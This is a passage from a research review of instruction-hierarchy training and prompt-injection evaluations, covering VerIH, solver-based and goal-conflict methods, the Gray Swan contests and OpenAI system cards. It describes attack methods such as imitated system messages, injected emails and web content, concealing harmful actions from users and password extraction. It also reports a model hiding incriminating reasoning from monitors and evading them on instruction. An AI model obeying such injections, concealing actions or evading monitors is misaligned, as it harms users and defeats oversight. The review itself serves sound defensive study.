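Zheng and colleagues' dataset, VerIH, also has rules that a program can check, but its conflicts are fixed in advance, as are the examples in the other two methods. In *Hierarchical Alignment*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a logic solver to decide which instructions a model should follow. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two complete tasks.

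| Method | Training data | Conflicts during training | Adaptive attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| IH-Challenge | easy rules with checking programs | revised against the current model | people and a trained attacker |
| VerIH | 7,192 examples, half rewritten to conflict | fixed | none reported |
| Logic solver | 43,380 examples, 30,594 with conflicts | fixed | none reported |
| Goal conflicts | 9,544 pairs of answers, all for conflicts | fixed | none |

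To build VerIH, Zheng and colleagues took ordinary instruction-following examples and had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite half of the user messages to contradict the rule in the system message. For instance, one system message required highlighted sections, so Claude added a ban on special formatting to the user's request for a meal plan. The rule didn't change, so the program that checked whether responses followed it still worked. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning, adding an instruction to the system message to reason about how the system and user messages relate.

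Guo and colleagues criticize this dataset because some of its tasks are hard in themselves, and Zheng and colleagues' own quality check supports this criticism. Claude's answers passed on only 66.4% of the examples without a conflict, so a low reward often reflects the difficulty of the rule. Guo and colleagues also say that VerIH makes over-refusal more likely. This claim has less support, because the five models trained with reasoning still responded properly to 96 to 98% of harmless requests on the jailbreak test.

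The solver method breaks a conversation into separate instructions and has GPT-5-mini mark the pairs that contradict each other. Let $z_i$ be 1 if the model should follow instruction $i$ and 0 if it should drop it. The solver maximizes

$$\sum_i B^{K-A_i} z_i \quad \text{subject to } z_i + z_j \leq 1 \text{ for each conflicting pair}$$

where $A_i$ is 0 for system instructions, 1 for user instructions and 2 for other text, $K$ is the number of levels, and $B$ is a large number. With $B=10$ and $K=3$, the three kinds of instruction are worth 1,000, 100 and 10 points. Suppose that the system asks for JSON and the user asks for an advertisement in plain text. Following the JSON rule and writing the advertisement earns 1,100 points, while giving up JSON for plain text earns only 200. The solver therefore drops the request for plain text and keeps the rest of the user's request, which the feasible-set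 rule, read literally, would discard.

Yang and colleagues used these decisions to label right and wrong answers, then trained models on them in three ways. One way uses a new loss with a "semantic" term, which is supposed to build the hierarchy into the model. If $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the average log probabilities per token of the right and wrong answers, that term is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s_w}}{e^{s_w}+e^{s_l}} = -\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)$$

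The loss already contains a preference term of the same form, $-\log\sigma((s_w-s_l)/\tau)$, so the new term only repeats the comparison at a different scale. The logic affects training only through the labels. This version barely improved rule following and did worse than standard preference training, though its lower learning rate may partly explain the small improvement.

In the goal-conflict method, the system message and the user's message are each an instruction to transform the other. For example, if the system message is an instruction to reverse the user's message, and the user asks for the system message in capitals, the right answer is the user's message spelled backwards. Chen and colleagues wrote programs for 99 such transformations, paired every transformation with every other in both orders, and removed 158 unsuitable pairs. The programs generated both the right and wrong answers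 for preference training.

Before training, six models gave the exact right answer on these tasks in only 9.7 to 55.0% of cases, and most models often chose the right task but carried it out incorrectly. Tasks this hard would be a serious problem for reinforcement learning, but preference training can work with them because it supplies the correct answer.

### Transfer to unseen conflicts

Training with VerIH raised Qwen3 8B's score on IHEval's conflicts from 46.5% to 63.5% when the model was given the same note about reasoning before and after training. Nearly half of this gain may come from practice at following rules, because training on the same number of examples without conflicts raised the score to 54.0%. The gain carried over to conversations with several turns, where the score rose from 40.6% to 84.5%. On tool conflicts, which the training data lacked, the score rose only from 33.3%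 to 38.7%.

Newer models may benefit less from VerIH. The note alone raised Qwen3.6 35B's score on IHEval's conflicts from 71.1% to 91.0%, and training added only 1.5 points. On OpenAI's tests of compliance with its Model Spec, adding the note and OpenAI's usage policy raised Qwen3 8B's score from 74.3% to 86.6%, and training raised it to 89.7%.

The solver method raised some IHEval scores and lowered others. Preference training raised Qwen3 4B's score on language-detection conflicts from 4.5 to 70.7, but lowered its score for resisting attempts to hijack a password check from 13.1 to 9.8. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 13.8 to 41.9 on single-turn formatting conflicts, but its language-detection score fell from 95.4 to 47.9 when the instructions agreed. Supervised training did more damage, lowering Llama's formatting score in multi-turn conversations without conflicts from 81.6 to 27.4.

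Prompting alone could produce some of the improvement. Preference training raised Qwen3 4B's score on conflicts in a workplace-chat tool from 1.0 to 76.0, but telling the original model to reason step by step raised it to 80.0.

Training on goal conflicts gave the most consistent gains of the three methods. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B on four benchmarks, including IHEval, IH-Benchmark and a multilingual test by Moon and colleagues. They divided each score under conflict by the score without conflict. Training raised this ratio by 34.3 points for Qwen and 19.4 for Gemma. Both models improved in all ten categories, which included tool use and several languages, although the training data contained only system and user messages in English. Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed by less than 2 points.

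Chen and colleagues argue that IH-Challenge and NVIDIA's HieraSuite, another training set, lack goal conflicts. Adding such conflicts to a subset of HieraSuite raised the ratio by a further 18.0 points for Qwen and 10.5 for Gemma. They didn't run the same experiment with IH-Challenge, so it is unclear how much goal conflicts would add to training that already includes an active attacker.

The models may still have learned a shortcut, because the system message always comes first and a model that obeys the first message would get every training example right. A model can't succeed by preferring one kind of task, as Wang and colleagues' first model did, because every pair of instructions also appears with the roles reversed. In a few cases, the ratio exceeded 100%, meaning a model did better with a conflict than without one. Chen and colleagues interpret this as over-defense and recommend adding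 examples without conflicts.

### Missing adaptive and outside tests

It is unknown whether any of these three methods would withstand an adaptive attacker. Chen and colleagues say they didn't test against one, and Zheng and colleagues list automated attacks among the tests still needed. VerIH reduced the success rate of Tensor Trust's fixed attacks on Qwen3 8B from 49.1% to 32.6%. On the small Phi-4 reasoning model, it raised the rate from 39.5% to 57.9%, while making the model much more willing to answer permitted requests.

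SecAlign's failure under adaptive attack is a reason to be cautious about the goal-conflict method in particular, because the two share a lead researcher, a loss function and a basic design. The new method's more varied conflicts might make it more robust, but only an adaptive test could show that.

All the reported gains for these four methods come from the teams that developed them. According to The Decoder, GPT-5-Mini-R is an internal model, so it is hard for outsiders to repeat the human attacks. They can train other models on IH-Challenge, though, because OpenAI published the tasks and checking programs. VerIH's data and code are also public.

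Zeng and colleagues report that V-Steer, their steering method, matches or beats the best training-based method at three of four model sizes. This comparison also used fixed benchmarks, so it casts doubt on whether training is needed to resolve ordinary conflicts but doesn't show which approach would better withstand an attacker.

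## Developers' reports and public contests on deployed models

Most of the specially trained models described so far exist only for research. Evidence about the models people use comes mostly from system cards, in which developers report their own safety tests of a new model, and from public contests in which hundreds of people attack the models for prize money. Developers report large improvements in their latest models, but no single test covers models from 2024 to the present.

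### GPT-4o mini in 2024

GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, was the first model with hierarchy training that OpenAI offered its customers. OpenAI claimed that the training helped the model resist jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract the system prompt. Olivier Godement of OpenAI went further in an interview quoted by BTW Media, answering "That's exactly it" when asked whether the training should stop attacks that tell a model to ignore all previous instructions.

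People found counterexamples almost immediately. The programmer Simon Willison, in his blog entry *19th July 2024*, passed on a short message that made gpt-4o-mini abandon a system prompt about translating English into French. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tested the model for part of a weekend and concluded, in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini* on his blog Embrace The Red, that system instructions were "still not a security boundary". In *22nd July 2024*, Willison summarized Rehberger's finding as the instruction hierarchy having little impact on common injection methods.

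Informal tests like these show that attacks still worked, but they don't measure how much harder the training had made it to attack the model. Later controlled studies, including *Control Illusion* and Mu and colleagues' *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), found the model unreliable even without an attacker.

### OpenAI's hierarchy tests on Claude

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), focused on other behavior, such as flattery, self-preservation and helping people do harm.

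OpenAI used three hierarchy tests. In two of them, the system message contains a secret, and the score is how often the model keeps it from a user who tries to extract it. Both Claude models and o3 protected a password every time. On a harder version with a secret phrase, the Claude models matched or slightly beat o3 and o4-mini. In the third test, the user tries over several turns to persuade the model to ignore a system instruction. The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 and further ahead of the others.

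The third comparison, however, gives Claude an advantage, because human red-teamers wrote the user's messages while attacking particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed the same messages to Claude. The messages were adaptive attacks only on the models they were written against, and every other model faced them as fixed attacks. OpenAI acknowledges this and cautions against strict comparisons. Red-teamers attacking Claude directly would probably have found more effective messages, and even some of the replayed ones succeeded when the user kept repeating a demand.

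Counting leaks also misses some failures to follow the hierarchy, because a model can keep the secret and still disobey the system message. Some of the system messages prescribe an exact reply to a wrong password. In one such case, o3 gave a standard refusal instead, and in another, Sonnet 4 introduced itself as Claude and declined to take part. Opus 4 once recognized the attack and decided to reveal nothing, but then quoted the password while explaining that the user's input didn't match it.

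Both companies had relaxed some of the safeguards outside their models, so the results apply to the models rather than the products built on them. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, even though they did best on conflicts between system and user messages. This is a reason not to treat a good hierarchy score as a general measure of safety.

### The Gray Swan contests

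Gray Swan, an AI security company, has organized two large contests with published results. In both, people attacked anonymous models running as agents and revised their attacks after seeing how the agents responded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the first contest, held in March and April 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers the second.

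| | Contest of 2025 | Contest published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Who carries the attack | the user or outside content | outside content only |
| Must the attack stay hidden from the user? | no | yes, in most scenarios |

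The agents in the 2025 contest had policies to follow. A shopping agent, for example, had information that its user was 14 and therefore couldn't legally buy a gun. Automated judges scored the attacks, and experts from the British and American government AI institutes reviewed appeals. Contestants made every model violate its policies repeatedly, on every kind of behavior they targeted. One of the most common methods was to imitate a new system message, and variants worked on all the models. Ye and colleagues found in the laboratory that models have trouble telling real system text from imitations, and the contest showed the same problem in models on the market in 2025.

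Attacks through outside content succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks by the user. The two kinds of attack were tested in different scenarios, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of where the attack came from. The gap was even wider for prohibited actions, at 36.8% compared with 4.2%, so a different mix of categories can't fully explain it.

The two contests' success rates use different denominators. The first contest's paper reports an overall rate of 12.7%, calculated per user session, and one session may contain several attempts. Per attempt, the rate is about 3.4% (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts). For the second contest, Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by all attempts, which gives 3.2% overall. Counting only the attempts that contestants submitted for judging would give 12.8%.

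In the second contest, the attacker controlled one piece of content, such as an email, a code comment or part of a web page. The attacker could read the conversation so far and knew which harmful action to aim for. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, the attack succeeded only if the agent took that action and gave the user a final answer that didn't reveal it. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

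Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model, with attacks succeeding in 0.5% of attempts. The rates were 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least robust. Meta SecAlign 70B was also tested. Its developers had trained it specifically against injections, but Dziemian and colleagues place it among the open-weight models, which were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT models.

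The requirement to hide the attack lowers all of these rates. Only 23.7% of the harmful actions that contestants got Opus 4.5 to take also passed the concealment check, so the model took the harmful action, whether or not it was concealed, in roughly 2% of attempts. An operator worried about stolen data would care about the 2%, since the data is gone whether or not the user notices.

A low success rate per attempt also doesn't show how many scenarios contestants eventually broke. They made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, with a 0.5% success rate, and succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. The formula for repeated attempts predicts about 30 broken scenarios, assuming about 324 attempts on each and a constant 0.5% chance of success. The model's failures were evidently concentrated in certain scenarios, as GPT-5-Mini-R's seem to have been.

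For that reason, the steady rise in the number of successful attacks on each model throughout the contest is less alarming than it looks. Dziemian and colleagues take it as a sign that even robust models remain vulnerable under sustained pressure, but repeated successes in a scenario that somebody has already broken would produce the same rise. It doesn't show that more attempts would have broken the other 24 scenarios.

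Single-turn attacks could succeed more often than Dziemian and colleagues found, although they describe their rates as an upper bound because a real attacker would rarely see the conversation. The contestants could not see the agents' full tool definitions, and better-paid or more skilled attackers might have done better. But most of the models ran with reasoning turned off, which may have made them easier to attack than the versions customers use. In a later replay of the attacks, 35% succeeded against Kimi K2 without reasoning and 30% with it.

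### What happens when developers replay contest attacks

Gray Swan turned the successful attacks from both contests into test sets. The 2025 set has 4,700 attacks, which the researchers ran on 19 models. One attack per scenario succeeded in 20 to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, the success rate approached 100% for most models, including some that hadn't been in the contest.

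These sets are harder than most fixed sets because every attack in them has worked on some model, but the results depend heavily on which model the attacks came from. In the second contest's set of 2,679 attacks, the 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A set drawn mainly from weak models will therefore make a strong model look more robust than it is.

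Attacks collected in a contest will make a model released afterward look more robust than it is. Gemini 3 Pro, released too late for the contest, failed against 16% of the attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the improvement is probably real, but the set includes attacks that contestants wrote against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none written against Gemini 3 Pro.

Developers may also have seen the attacks. Gray Swan gave each participating company the successful attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, to support research on robustness. Training on these attacks is a sensible way to fix weaknesses, but a company that does so can no longer use similar attacks as an independent test. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also co-wrote the paper, though the organizers randomized the models' names so that contestants couldn't easily single one out.

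### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's recent system cards rely on an automated attacker called GPT-Red. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI trained it through self-play, in which models improve by competing against each other. OpenAI tests the instruction hierarchy with direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the system or developer message.

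OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, released in September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The direct figure for Sol comes from TechRepublic's account of the earlier card.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks by GPT-Red, per attack | about 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Indirect attacks by GPT-Red, per attack | 3.77 | 0.21 |
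| Gray Swan's contest attacks, within 15 attempts | 27.0 | 8.5 |
| Instructions on a planted message board | 52 | 0 |

The direct test is now too easy to be informative. Both models resist more than 99.9% of the attacks, and OpenAI describes the test as saturated. A score of 99.99% means that GPT-Red now finds almost no direct attacks that work, but a person or a different program might have less trouble finding them.

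The results for indirect attacks support this caution. Astra's failure rate against GPT-Red was about one-eighteenth of Sol's. The Gray Swan test, which used 1,810 attacks from contest rounds in early 2026, estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed at 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra. If every attempt had the same chance, these figures would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, only a three- or fourfold improvement. The conversion is rough because the published figures are averages over many scenarios. Still, the smaller improvement is what one would expect if part of Astra's gain were specific to GPT-Red, which OpenAI also used to train it.

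OpenAI handled this problem more carefully in its jailbreak tests. Half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak sets came from an attacker that was not used in training. In another test, attackers that were also new to Astra could adapt to its answers over several turns, and Astra passed only if it withstood every attempt in the attacker's budget. Astra did better than earlier models in both tests. However, OpenAI had chosen the fixed prompts because they defeated earlier models, so Sol was bound to do badly on them.

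The message-board test shows how much a failure rate depends on the situation. In the test, an agent with a browsing task finds a board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. Sol followed such instructions 52% of the time, although fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded against it. Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI designed the test to provoke this behavior and revised it repeatedly. If OpenAI used Sol to make those revisions, the comparison favors the newer model, as a replayed attack does.

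Newer or more capable models don't always resist attacks better. TechRepublic reports that indirect attacks succeeded 3.32% of the time against GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% against GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 3.77% against Sol, the family's top model. In the Gray Swan contest, the most capable Claude model was also the most robust, but across all 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness, which could easily be due to chance.

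These scores are worth comparing only between models given the same test in the same card, so they don't form a history of the hierarchy's progress. OpenAI has retired two older injection tests because recent models had saturated them, and it warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable. A model's score can also vary between tests of the same boundary. In OpenAI's results for IH-Challenge, GPT-5-Mini scored 0.84 on conflicts between system and user and 0.96 on TutorJailbreak, another internal test of that boundary. The rise from 84% in that report to 99.99% for Astra is therefore weak evidence of how much the training improved.

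### Testing a model and testing a protected product

A product such as ChatGPT surrounds its model with other safeguards, including programs that screen messages and monitors that watch what an agent does. Suppose that the model obeys a share $p$ of injected instructions and the safeguards stop a share $b$ of the resulting actions. The product then fails at the rate

$$p(1-b)$$

If the model obeys 3% of injections and the safeguards stop 90% of the resulting actions, the product fails on 0.3% of injections. A model that obeys only 0.3% would fail equally often with no safeguards. A test of the whole product would give the same result for both, but a customer who runs the first model without the safeguards will see ten times as many failures. This calculation also underestimates the failure rate against attackers who adapt, because they can look for text that gets past both the model and the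 safeguards.

According to the Astra card, OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers it uses in production. For Gray Swan's attacks, it used what it calls a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" of Astra. If Sol was tested without equivalent safeguards, some of the drop from 27.0% to 8.5% comes from the safeguards rather than the hierarchy training.

OpenAI gives its deployed agents a confirmation policy, which tells them when to ask the user before acting. In simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, the policy reduced the share of cases in which Sol caused harm, such as an unauthorized purchase or a data leak, from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. These tests measure carelessness as well as obedience, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that a lower-ranked instruction overrode a higher one.

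Some safeguards may weaken as models improve. OpenAI monitors its agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and it reports that Astra controls what it writes there better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. So although Astra resists injections better, one of the safeguards meant to catch the remaining failures may be less effective.

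Results also depend on the software that runs the agent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Reflection's open-weight model Beam with several competitors on versions of two injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Reflection used its own agent software, so it warns that the scores aren't directly comparable with published ones. The table gives the percentage of injected goals that the agents carried out.

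| Model | AgentDojo version | AgentDyn version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Beam | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0 | 17.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5 | 38.6 |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4 | 45.4 |

Beam did worse than several earlier open-weight models, a result Reflection had no obvious reason to publish unless it was true. Most models' rates hardly changed between benchmarks, but Muse Glimmer's differed almost sixfold. GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's own open-weight model, carried out about a third of the injected goals, so a developer's research on the instruction hierarchy doesn't protect every model it releases.

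Reflection also tested how agents respond to harmful requests from users. When the agents continued a prepared conversation, Beam complied in none of the cases and GPT-OSS-120B in 0.9%. When another model played the user and could adapt its requests for up to 15 turns, the rates were 14.5% for Beam and 47.0% for GPT-OSS-120B. The second test counted partial steps toward the harmful goal as failures, which explains some of the increase.

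Finally, Reflection tested the boundary between the model's maker and the developer who builds on it, which most of these evaluations leave out. It placed ten instructions, such as one to ignore safety training, in the system or developer message. It found that giving Beam access to web search slightly reduced its refusals of harmful requests, and that the hostile instructions may have reduced them more. With an open-weight model, anyone can write the system message, and safeguards outside the model exist only if whoever runs it adds them.
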